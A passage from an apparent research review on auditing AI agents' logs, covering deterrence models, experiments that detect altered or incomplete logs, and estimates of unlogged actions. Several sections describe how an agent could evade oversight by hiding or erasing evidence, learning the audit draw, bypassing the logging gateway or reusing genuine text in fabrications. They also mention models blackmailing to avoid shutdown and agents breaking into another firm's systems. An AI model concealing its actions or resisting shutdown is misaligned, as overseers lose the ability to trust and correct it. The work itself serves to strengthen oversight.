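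To prevent this, the auditor and the firm agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what the firm registered. If the firm registered a list and then abandoned it, the audit fails. A real fault at one server can also fail the audit, but allowing a retry would let the firm blame the server whenever it disliked the sample.

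None of these measures helps with an action missing from every independent record. A party that expects an audit will prefer routes that bypass the gateway, so stricter checks on the gateway's list may make the bound on unlisted actions less reliable.

### Detection and deterrence

A risk limit holds for any pattern of omissions fixed before the sample is drawn, whatever the reasons for them. Expecting an audit may also deter people or agents from leaving actions out of the log, but that depends on what they want, what they know and what happens to them afterwards.

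An audit can have a good risk limit and still deter very little. If an audit checks 594 of 40,000 actions, a single omission has a 98.5% chance of going undetected. If the agent or operator weighs gains against penalties, the penalty has to be more than 67 times the gain to deter the omission.

Economists study this choice with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes cases in which the inspected party manipulates the data to hide what it did. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) presents the standard version, which needs only four numbers. For a log, suppose the operator gains 1 by omitting an action and incurs a penalty of 10 if the auditor finds out. Each check lowers the auditor's payoff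 by 1, and finding an omission raises it by 5.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator omits the action | Operator −9, auditor 4 | Operator 1, auditor 0 |
| Operator logs the action | Operator 0, auditor −1 | Operator 0, auditor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, the operator logs everything, and then the auditor has no reason to check. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at the rate that makes the other indifferent between its two options. The auditor is indifferent when the omission rate times 5 equals the cost of 1, so the operator omits 20% of actions. The operator is indifferent when the checking rate times 10 equals the gain of 1, so the auditor checks 10%.

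Doubling the penalty to 20 leaves the omission rate at 20%, because the auditor responds by halving the checking rate to 5%. Halving the cost of a check lowers the omission rate to 10%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same effect for one AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it. Raising the solver's penalty makes the auditor check less often, and how often the solver misbehaves depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

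The result changes if the auditor commits to a checking rate and announces it. At any rate above 10%, the operator in the table does best by logging everything, and doubling the penalty now halves the rate that the auditor needs. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally for as long as inspections remain. But the auditor then pays for checks that find nothing and would save money by skipping them, so others must be able to enforce the commitment. A public draw helps because anyone can see which 594 actions the auditor was supposed to check.

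The paradox also depends on how the players arrive at their choices. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite groups whose members copy more successful peers instead of calculating an equilibrium. High penalties tended to eliminate violations, as did penalties barely above the gain from a violation. Moderate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were very rare, the penalty stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on how common violations were at the start. Nobody has established which kind of learning best describes an AI agent under audit, so a firm can't use these models to decide how large a penalty to set.

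### Choosing which actions to check most often

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask how to divide checks among categories. Their agents are people who apply for benefits or credit, not AI systems. Each applicant has a type but may claim to be another type that receives more. The authority announces how often it will audit each type of claim. An applicant who lies receives an average of the payment for the false claim minus the audit rate times the penalty.

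In their example, honest low-type applicants receive 1, high-type applicants receive 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. A low-type applicant who lies expects 2 − 4 × the audit rate, which is less than the honest payoff of 1 if the authority audits more than a quarter of high claims. At exactly a quarter, low-type applicants are indifferent and might all lie, so the authority should audit slightly more than that. If it can't audit a quarter of the applicants, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the high type, and the best policy is to use every audit on high claims.

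The same reasoning supports checking serious actions more often. If hiding an email is worth 1, hiding a payment is worth 50 and the penalty for either is 100, the auditor needs to check more than 1% of emails and more than 50% of payments to deter both. Classifying actions correctly matters even more here than in benefit claims. Applicants who exaggerate move into the category that the authority watches most closely, while an agent hiding a payment would want it to look like a routine email, which is checked less often.

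Das and colleagues also find that a higher penalty never hurts the authority, because it can audit less and still get the same behaviour. The authority also gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims it receives, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments and no single applicant can affect the overall pattern. That last condition could easily fail in a log audit, because one operator may be responsible for every omission.

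Penalties also affect some parties more than others. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies a firm that must audit everyone at the same rate, although some agents lose much less than others when an audit exposes them. It proves that deterring all of them is optimal only as the cost of audits approaches zero. Some cheating can therefore persist under the best affordable policy, even if the audits work properly.

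### When concealment can defeat the check

Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drop that assumption. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. If it takes the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider commits to a random choice of evaluators, sets the size of the penalty and writes the agent's training objective.

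More auditing can catch fewer violators, as an invented example shows. An agent gains nothing from the authorized action and 10 from a violation, but it loses 50 if an audit exposes the violation. An audit always exposes an unhidden violation. The agent can give up 4 to hide the violation, which reduces the chance that an audit exposes it to one in five.

| Audit probability | Payoff from an open violation | Payoff from a hidden violation | What the agent does | Chance of exposure if it violates |
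|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 5.5 | Violates openly | 5% |
| 15% | 2.5 | 4.5 | Violates and hides it | 3% |
| 70% | −25 | −1 | Takes the authorized action | Not applicable |

When the audit probability rises from 5% to 15%, the agent keeps violating but now finds it worthwhile to hide the violation, so the catch rate falls from 5% to 3%. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general, and that an agent that keeps violating can also do more harm to third parties. A firm that finds fewer omissions after expanding its audits therefore can't assume that fewer occurred.

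To deter the agent in the table, the audit probability has to exceed a threshold. For each way of hiding the violation, the threshold is

(gain − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance that an audit still exposes it × penalty)

and the auditor needs to exceed the largest of these. An open violation gives 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, and a hidden one gives 6 ÷ (0.2 × 50), or 60%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the thresholds to 1% and 3%. Penalties this large are often impossible for people, who have limited wealth and can refuse the job, but the provider of an AI agent writes the objective and can choose the scale.

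Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Gans and Holden conclude that the penalty and the timing of the draw were at fault when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although the evidence survived.

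Suppose the agent can erase all the evidence, and doing so lowers its payoff by 4. The chance of exposure in the formula is then zero, and the agent gains 6 from the violation whatever the penalty, even if the provider audits every action. The provider has to deter the violation some other way, such as by making erasure lower the payoff by more than 10, or by giving the agent more than 6 for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task. For a log audit, this is another reason to keep the gateway's records where neither the agent nor its operator can delete them.

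Learning the draw in advance weakens large penalties in a similar way. Suppose finding out whether an audit is coming reduces the agent's payoff by 2, and the agent violates openly only when none is coming. With an audit probability of *a*, its average payoff is (1 − *a*) × 10 − 2, which is positive unless *a* is at least 80%. The penalty doesn't appear in this expression because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden point out that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable to this. Drawing the sample after the month ends prevents it, since the random number doesn't exist while the agent is working.

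Large penalties have another weakness if the check sometimes accuses an honest agent. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent in training that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. If developers withhold the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating as long as

detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for concealed cheating > cost of concealment

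with the cost measured as a share of the reward. If the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, concealment pays unless it costs at least 70% of the reward. An added fine widens the gap between the two. On an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, the fine stops concealed cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour, and the fine is large enough. Suppose concealed cheating still pays 0.8 of the reward before any fine, and the monitor flags it 10% of the time. With false alarms at 2%, the fine has to be more than 0.8 ÷ 0.08, or 10 times the reward. With false alarms at 9%, it has to be more than 80 times, and at 10% no fine works.

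Developers who penalise an agent for every omission an audit finds could train it to make omissions that the audit misses. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that developers keep out of training. For a log, developers could use the gateway's list in training and reserve snapshots of the affected database for the auditor. If the gateway's list showed fewer omissions over time but the snapshots did not, the agent might have learned to avoid the gateway. The comparison works only if the auditor knows how often the list and the snapshots each miss an action.

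### How far the models apply to real agents and firms

These models derive what an agent would do if it ranked actions by stated gains and losses. They can't show that real agents rank actions this way, or how much an agent loses by concealing an action. Gans and Holden acknowledge that an AI agent may lose nothing by hiding an action if it uses the provider's computers to hide it, and that a penalty written into the objective may not change which action the agent prefers. Hochberg's equations assume a separate policy for each level of the agent's confidence, whereas a real model uses the same weights at every level.

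There is some evidence that announcing audits changes how language models behave. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three frontier models in a scenario in which earlier models had blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. The instructions gave an audit probability between 0 and 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning referred to the probability more often. But blackmail is a different act from leaving an entry out of a log, and the experiment varied what the models read about audits, not how often anyone carried them out.

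An operator may respond to audits in ways that an agent can't. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a firm that can redesign its harmful conduct each time a regulator detects it, forcing the regulator to start detection again. In this model, when penalties are limited and investment in monitoring is too low, extra monitoring can create more enforcement work without reducing the harm. An operator could similarly move its unlogged actions to a new route each time an auditor found the old one. Successive audits might then each find and close a route, which would look like progress, while the number of omissions stayed the same.

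## Experiments comparing an agent's log with an outside record

Zhao proved that an auditor needs a record from outside the harness. Dai and colleagues measured how much such a record helps in practice. They ran real coding agents, altered some of the logs and tried two ways of finding the alterations. In the first, people and language models read only the logs. In the second, a script compared the logs with a record that the harness did not write.

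### How the experiment worked

The experiment used five harnesses. Three are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode), and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). The agents had to repair faulty software in fourteen tasks. Eight recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Each harness attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes.

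The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, and another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next 84 used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed every comparison rule before the GPT-5.5 runs began, so they could not adjust the rules to fit those logs.

For the reading test, 115 logs from the Claude runs were each copied with one item changed. An item is a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. Of the copies, 46 had an item removed, 28 had one rewritten, and 41 had an invented one added.

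The first version of the editing script left clues that would have made the test too easy, such as token counts that still included a deleted message. A model shown both copies side by side picked the altered one 84% of the time. After five rounds of repairs, the same model was right 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. A model from another vendor was still right 61% of the time, so some clues probably remained. They were probably mostly in the fabrications, because that model picked the right copy for only 17 of the 46 omissions.

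### What readers noticed in the log alone

Three language models read one log at a time, along with the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs.

They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered the log. Twenty people also took this test. Three of them read each copy, and the majority decided.

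| Reader | Unaltered logs flagged | Altered logs flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 49% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 49% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 85% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Human majority | 10% | 37% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini flagged the highest share of altered logs, 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Gemini and Claude each flagged exactly 50 more altered logs than unaltered ones, out of 115 of each. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with an omission and 20% of the unaltered logs, so it could barely detect omissions.

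*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can mislead when reported without the false-alarm rate. The test used a simulated customer support desk, where each faulty run was a correct run with one step changed. In four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply stayed the same. A model that was given only the customer's request and the final reply had no way to detect these faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

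When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. This result would not carry over to incomplete logs. One of the faults was a refund issued without the required eligibility check, which the model could notice because the written procedure called for that step. The log would look the same if the agent had made the check but the harness had failed to record it. If the harness failed to record an email that no procedure required, the model would have no missing step to notice.

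Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if few logs are incomplete. If 10 of 1,000 logs are missing an entry, a reader with Claude's detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 4 of those 10 and about 52 of the other 990.

Dai and colleagues also made one harness, aider, write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain over these logs flagged none of the 28 runs.

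When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest logs, a difference too small to be useful. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

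The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. Claude rated 87% of the passages it quoted as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69%. Gemini's rating was 96% against a true figure of 41%, and DeepSeek's was 94% against 48%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how well supported its verdict is.

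### Why it is hard to notice what is missing

Language models can miss omissions even when given the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores for overlooking removed lines or listing wrong ones. The best model averaged 71, and none scored above 40 on changes to computer code. The three models tested on finding inserted lines scored at least 86.

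The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and in a log audit usually only a few are. Scores rose by about 36% on average when a marker showed where each missing line had been, but an auditor doesn't know where the gaps are. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. In any case, ordinary software can compare two texts line by line.

Software can't do this if the two records describe the same events in different words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case, in which AI systems draft notes of medical consultations and a second model checks each note against the transcript. The transcript corresponds to the gateway's record, and the note to the agent's log. The researchers removed one fact from each of 293 notes and added or altered something in another 202.

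They then tested whether a model would score each flawed note below its correct version, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight ways of setting up the model, it did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions. An auditor would have only one version of each note, and so could not compare scores in this way. Among the setups that wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the correct notes, none flagged more than 9.6% of the notes with an omission. Two setups reached 9.6%, and the better one wrongly flagged 7.4% of the correct notes.

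Breaking the task into smaller questions helped. One method, which lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods missed most omissions, and they failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

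For a log audit, this favours giving the checker one gateway action at a time and asking for the matching log entry. Handing over both records and asking whether anything is missing would probably work much worse. When Dai and colleagues also gave their readers the second record, the share of runs in which the readers named the fault barely changed. They did not test whether the second record helped readers notice alterations.

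It's less clear that people find omissions harder to spot than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests they may, because a reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of other errors. The people in Dai and colleagues' test flagged omissions more often than rewrites, though there were only 28 rewrites. In both studies, people missed most errors of each kind.

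### How the script compares the two records

The second record, which Dai and colleagues call the ledger, comes from the sandbox in which the agent runs. The comparison works as follows:

1. During the run, a proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A separate monitor records every process that starts and every file that changes.
2. After the run, a script splits the harness's log into items. Each log format needs its own splitting rule, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code.
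3. The script takes each message in the ledger and searches for the same text in the log. A message that is not there is a suspected omission.
4. The script then takes each item in the log and searches for it in the ledger. An item that is not there is a suspected fabrication or rewrite.
5. The script ignores a few kinds of text that a harness may properly write for itself, such as a closing message that it never sends to the model.

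The script found every omission and fabrication in the 28 logs that aider falsified as it ran. In the harder tests, the script received one unfamiliar log at a time, without the unaltered original.

| Logs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total found | Unaltered logs flagged in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
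| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, other two harnesses, added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing because Dai and colleagues wrote the rules before seeing those logs. On the DeepSeek runs, they reduced false alarms from 37 to 1 by adding exemptions after reading the logs. Most of the 37 came from a final tool output that the harness logged but never sent to the model. The script flagged all 199 unaltered logs when it compared each one with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

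One figure in the last row depends on a correction. Dai and colleagues' preregistered scoring program could not properly read opencode's exported database and counted only 3 of the 8 omissions there as found. After they decoded the export, the count was 8 of 8.

Of the five fabrications the method missed on the DeepSeek runs, three repeated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the log that the rules don't cover. In the main GPT-5.5 test, it missed one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output to the model, so the proxy had no copy.

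Dai and colleagues also gave a model the script's rules and asked it to add fabrications that the script would miss. The script caught all 65 attempts with new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only that the sentence was somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version generally lets each ledger item match only one log item, like the one-to-one matching recommended earlier for emails. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

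In another experiment, altered software reported to both the model and the log that a failing test had passed, and the proxy's copy contained the same false result. The sandbox had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. This record exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

An operator who controls the sandbox could still rewrite the ledger. The model provider's stored copies offer some protection against this. In the main GPT-5.5 test, all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, which use streaming connections, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An auditor who plans to use the provider's records should first check that the provider keeps a copy of every call.

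### Gaps that nobody planted

The script also found gaps in logs that nobody had altered. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) were missing from the saved logs. The gaps affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs. In 21 cases SWE-agent had rejected a reply for containing several calls, and in 14 it had rejected an argument it did not recognise. It reported each rejection to the model but did not log it. The other two cases remain unexplained.

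The script missed four of the 19 incomplete logs, but only one in 30 of the planted omissions on the same set of runs. Testing with planted omissions may therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

Of the 365 unaltered logs from the three sets of runs, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of those 33, although it produced fewer than a quarter of all the logs. If other harnesses differ this much, a firm that uses several should audit each one separately, because the overall omission rate could be low even if one harness keeps very poor logs.

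None of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that would let an outsider find such gaps. Fourteen either keep no lasting record of a run or keep one that they may rewrite or delete in normal use. The other two only add to their records, but the same software writes every entry. Earlier versions of the frameworks were no better.

The evidence for this finding is fairly good but comes entirely from language models reading source code. Two people rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts, none of them about outside records, and agreed with 26 (79%), just short of the 80% standard Dai and colleagues had set. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

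### What the experiment does not test

All the runs were coding tasks that took a few minutes, whereas a deployed agent may work for days and use email, payment systems and databases. The proxy was the only way out of the sandbox during the main GPT-5.5 test, but a firm's agent may have other routes.

A script made a single change to each altered log. The model that tried to defeat the comparison only added fabrications. Nobody tested an agent that was trying to keep its own actions out of the ledger, or an operator who removed many related entries at once.

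The comparison also tests the log of the conversation between harness and model more than the log of the agent's actions. The ledger includes processes and changed files, but the script doesn't look for these in the harness's log, which has no matching entries. If the agent runs one program that changes fifty files, the script checks only that the log contains the command. It also skips text shorter than 20 characters, so it could miss that a short command that deletes a folder was removed from the log.

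No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. But Dai and colleagues registered their predictions before the later tests, and 45 of 59 held as written. They also released the logs and code so others could check the results.

### What the miss rate means for a sampled audit

In the running example, an auditor needs 598 clean checks if the checker never misses an omission. If the script does the checking, the correction for a fallible checker gives the sample sizes below. The last row uses whole logs because Dai and colleagues report how many incomplete logs the script flagged.

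| Evidence for the miss rate | Omissions missed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted omissions, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs | 2 of 95 (2%) | 611 |
| Planted omissions, Claude runs | 6 of 46 (13%) | 688 |
| SWE-agent's own gaps, GPT-5.5 runs | 4 of 19 logs (21%) | 758 |

Even the highest miss rate adds only 160 checks. But the correction assumes the script is about equally likely to miss any omission, and the results suggest otherwise. Most of its misses on the Claude runs came from logs that stored the same text twice, so when one copy was removed, the script still found the other. For the same reason, it would probably pass a log that recorded only one of two identical commands.

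If a script can do the matching, there is little reason to limit it to a sample. A script that compares all 40,000 actions and misses 2% of omissions has about a 98% chance of finding a single omission, while a person who checks 594 actions perfectly has a 1.5% chance. The person's time is better spent reviewing what the script reports. Some of those findings may be harmless. For example, cline had shortened long entries in 6 of 28 unaltered logs.

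An auditor can also check by hand a random sample of the actions that the script matched. Suppose the script finds 60 real omissions and matches the other 39,940 actions. The log should fail at 200 omissions, so the auditor has to show that fewer than 140 of the matches are wrong. At a 5% risk limit, this means checking 854 matches and finding no errors, which takes about 71 hours. The auditor has to look for a separate log entry for each action, because repeating the script's text search would repeat its mistakes.

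## Experiments estimating the actions missing from every log

Dai and colleagues could find gaps because the sandbox kept a nearly complete record of each run. Many firms have only incomplete records, but the overlap between them can help an auditor estimate how many actions appear in none. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists used it to count fish. They marked and released one catch, then checked what share of a second catch had marks. According to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021), John Graunt used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661.

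### An estimate from two incomplete records

Suppose an agent's log contains 900 actions. The end state, which is what the affected systems look like afterwards, shows 600 actions, and 540 of these are also in the log. The log therefore contains 90% of the actions that the end state shows. If it contains 90% of all the actions, the total is

900 × 600 ÷ 540 = 1,000

The two records together contain 960 different actions, so about 40 are in neither. Multiplying the 360 actions found only in the log by the 60 found only in the end state, and dividing by the 540 found in both, also gives 40.

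This calculation assumes that the records are independent, meaning that an action is equally likely to be in the log whether or not the end state shows it. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza, lists three more assumptions behind the simplest version of the method. The population must stay the same between the two lists, everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the matching between lists must be free of errors.

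If both logs lose the same actions, the estimate is too low. Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions, and the entries for two logs pass through the same relay, a program that forwards them to storage. An outage removes the same 100 actions from both logs. Each log independently records 90% of the other 900, so each contains 810 actions, and 729 are in both. The estimated total is 810 × 810 ÷ 729 = 900. The logs together show 891 actions, so an auditor would estimate that 9 are missing, when the true number is 109.

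The same thing happens if some actions are harder to record than others. Suppose that each log has a 90% chance of recording each of 500 easy actions and a 10% chance of recording each of 500 difficult ones. On average, each log contains 500 actions and 410 are in both, which gives an estimate of 610 instead of 1,000. Binette and Steorts prove that with two lists and large samples, differences of this kind can lower the estimate but not raise it.

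The size of the error depends on the odds ratio between the two records, which is the odds that the log contains an action if the end state shows it, divided by the odds if the end state doesn't. Independent records have an odds ratio of 1. The true number of actions missing from both records is the estimated number multiplied by the odds ratio. In the first example, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that 80 actions were missing from both records instead of 40. In the relay example, the odds ratio was about 12. The auditor can't calculate the odds ratio from the two records because it depends on the number of actions missing from both.

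A third record can help the auditor estimate how two of the records depend on each other, but only with another assumption about the actions missing from all three. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the observed data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend giving no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption. More data doesn't show which total is right, as Link (2003) found in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*.

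### How Theodoro tested the method on agent logs

Theodoro ran five studies of capture-recapture on agent logs. In the first four, agents worked through queues of tasks, and Theodoro then deleted entries from their complete logs. In the fifth, the live study, real logging software lost entries during outages.

The live study replayed 216 recorded sessions from agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. One program sent its actions through a gateway, and another sent them directly to a server. The service that carried out the actions counted them all, but the estimator had no access to this count. It used three incomplete records: each program's reports of its own calls, the access logs of the gateway and server, and the end state, including sent mail. The end state missed about two fifths of the actions because later tasks overwrote or reversed earlier ones.

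In the main condition, each run lasted about two minutes and included about 330 actions. Theodoro shut down the relays for both kinds of log at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The software used its default settings, so it gave up on some entries and skipped others. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run were missing from all three records.

One outage affected both logs, so their overlap says little about what they both lost. The estimator therefore combines them into a single list, which Theodoro calls telemetry, and compares that with the end state:

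actions in no record ≈ (only in the end state × only in telemetry) ÷ in both

In an average run, telemetry recorded 277 actions and missed 56. The end state showed 167 of the recorded actions and 33 of the missed ones, so 110 actions appeared only in telemetry. The formula gives 33 × 110 ÷ 167, or about 22 actions that appeared in neither, and the true number was about 23.

The estimator also gives a 95% interval, which should contain the true total in 95% of runs. An outage removes many neighbouring entries at once, so the auditor learns less from these losses than from the same number of separate ones. The estimator therefore measures how much the pattern of overlap varies between sessions and widens the interval accordingly.

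### What the live study found

Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main condition and excluded 23 for faults such as calls made too late. The table covers the other 277.

| Method | Runs in which the interval contained the true total | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state, widened interval | 269 | 3.9 |
| Telemetry and end state, standard interval | 250 | 4.0 |
| Gaps in the request numbers | 34 | 14.3 |
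| The two telemetry logs without the end state | 10 | 50.7 |
| The agent's own log, treated as complete | 0 | 62.0 |

Without the end state, the method's estimates were 54 actions too low on average, yet its intervals had a median width of only 3.6 actions. This is the same problem as in the relay example, and it was especially severe here because Theodoro always shut down both relays together. The estimates might be more accurate with two logs that failed at different times.

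Before the runs, Theodoro decided that the method would pass if the data showed that its intervals contained the true total at least 90% of the time. The method passed, with intervals that contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs (97%), although Theodoro had predicted that it wouldn't. If the 23 excluded runs are counted as failures, the result is 269 of 300 (90%), which is too close to the standard to show that the method met it.

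Most exclusions occurred around times when the laptop running the tests went to sleep or was low on battery, so they probably had little to do with the estimator. Twenty of the excluded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true total in 19 of them. With these runs included, the interval contained the true total in 288 of 300 runs (96%). This may be the fairest figure, but Theodoro calculated it after seeing the main results.

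The 277 runs also draw on the same 216 sessions, so they are not independent tests. Theodoro's best estimate of this effect leaves the method just above the 90% standard, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could put the method below it.

### Failures that leave no sign in the output

The earlier studies identified several situations in which the method gives a wrong answer without warning. One is inexact matching, which reduced interval coverage to 40.1% in one setting. If the software matches records by what an action did, it can pair two different actions that did the same thing, and the estimator then treats this false overlap as a relationship between the logs. Identifiers also have to be reliable. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the entries in all three records, coverage fell to 9.4%, and when 5% were forged, it fell to zero.

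The batch tool, which runs a script of many operations in one call, caused another failure. When the logs recorded each script as a single entry, coverage was 75.9%, and the average interval was 334 actions wide instead of 39. The estimator correctly reported missing actions in 99.5% of trials, but it also did so without the batch tool, so these reports did not reveal the problem. Giving each operation its own entry restored coverage to 94.9%, provided that entries disappeared one at a time. When a log lost all of a script's entries together, coverage was 46.9%.

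The most worrying failure occurs when the logs are more likely to lose actions that the end state can't show. Theodoro gradually raised the loss rate for those actions:

| Extra loss for actions the end state can't show | Interval coverage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 18.7% |
| 40% | 51.7% |
| 80% | 90.7% |

With 20% extra loss, the intervals were barely wider than with none, so an auditor would have no reason to doubt them. Coverage recovered at 80% only because the average interval was about 1,900 actions wide, too wide to be useful. Such loss could happen in a firm if a busy server dropped more records of temporary files than of lasting changes.

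Losing actions in blocks also makes the standard interval too narrow. When each loss removed 12 consecutive actions, coverage fell to 55.9%. The live study's method of widening the interval restored coverage to about 95%, but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. When all three records of a session shared the same loss rate, coverage was only 49.5% in one setting and 17.4% in the other, even with the wider interval.

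### When a sequence counter does better

An auditor can also count the gaps in a gateway's request numbers and estimate how many records are missing from the end. Theodoro compared this method with capture-recapture on logs with simulated losses.

| What happened to the records | Coverage, capture-recapture | Coverage, sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| Entries disappeared one at a time | 95.2% | 94.4% |
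| 20% extra loss for actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| Entries disappeared in blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0% |
| All three records of a session shared a loss rate | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions bypassed the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

The second and third rows differ slightly from the figures above because they come from separate sets of random losses. All the capture-recapture figures use the standard interval.

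The counter is the better choice if every action passes through it and records disappear independently. Its intervals were about a third narrower in the first row. But it can't count an action that never received a number, and it does badly if an outage removes a long run of records at the end.

### The six conditions

Theodoro concludes that an auditor can rely on the estimate only under six conditions:

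1. No trusted counter of every action is available. If there is one, the auditor should use it.
2. Records of the same action have an exact identifier in common, added by software that the model can't influence.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it took, and neither log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
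5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all the other actions.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An auditor has to check these assumptions by examining how the firm's systems work, because the estimate looks the same whether or not they hold. Theodoro provides a program that checks some of them from a description of the logs, but it can't verify that the description is correct.

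In the running example, the gateway's list and the agent's log share no identifier, so the second condition fails. That may not matter if few actions are alike. In the live study, the results were the same when the software ignored the identifiers. But the lack of a shared identifier would matter for an agent that sends hundreds of nearly identical emails.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check. The live study met it: across all the runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that telemetry lost and 60.4% of the rest. This was partly because sessions started at different times, so each outage affected some near the beginning and others near the end. The timing mattered because the end state showed only 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% from the last fifth, since later work had less time to be overwritten.

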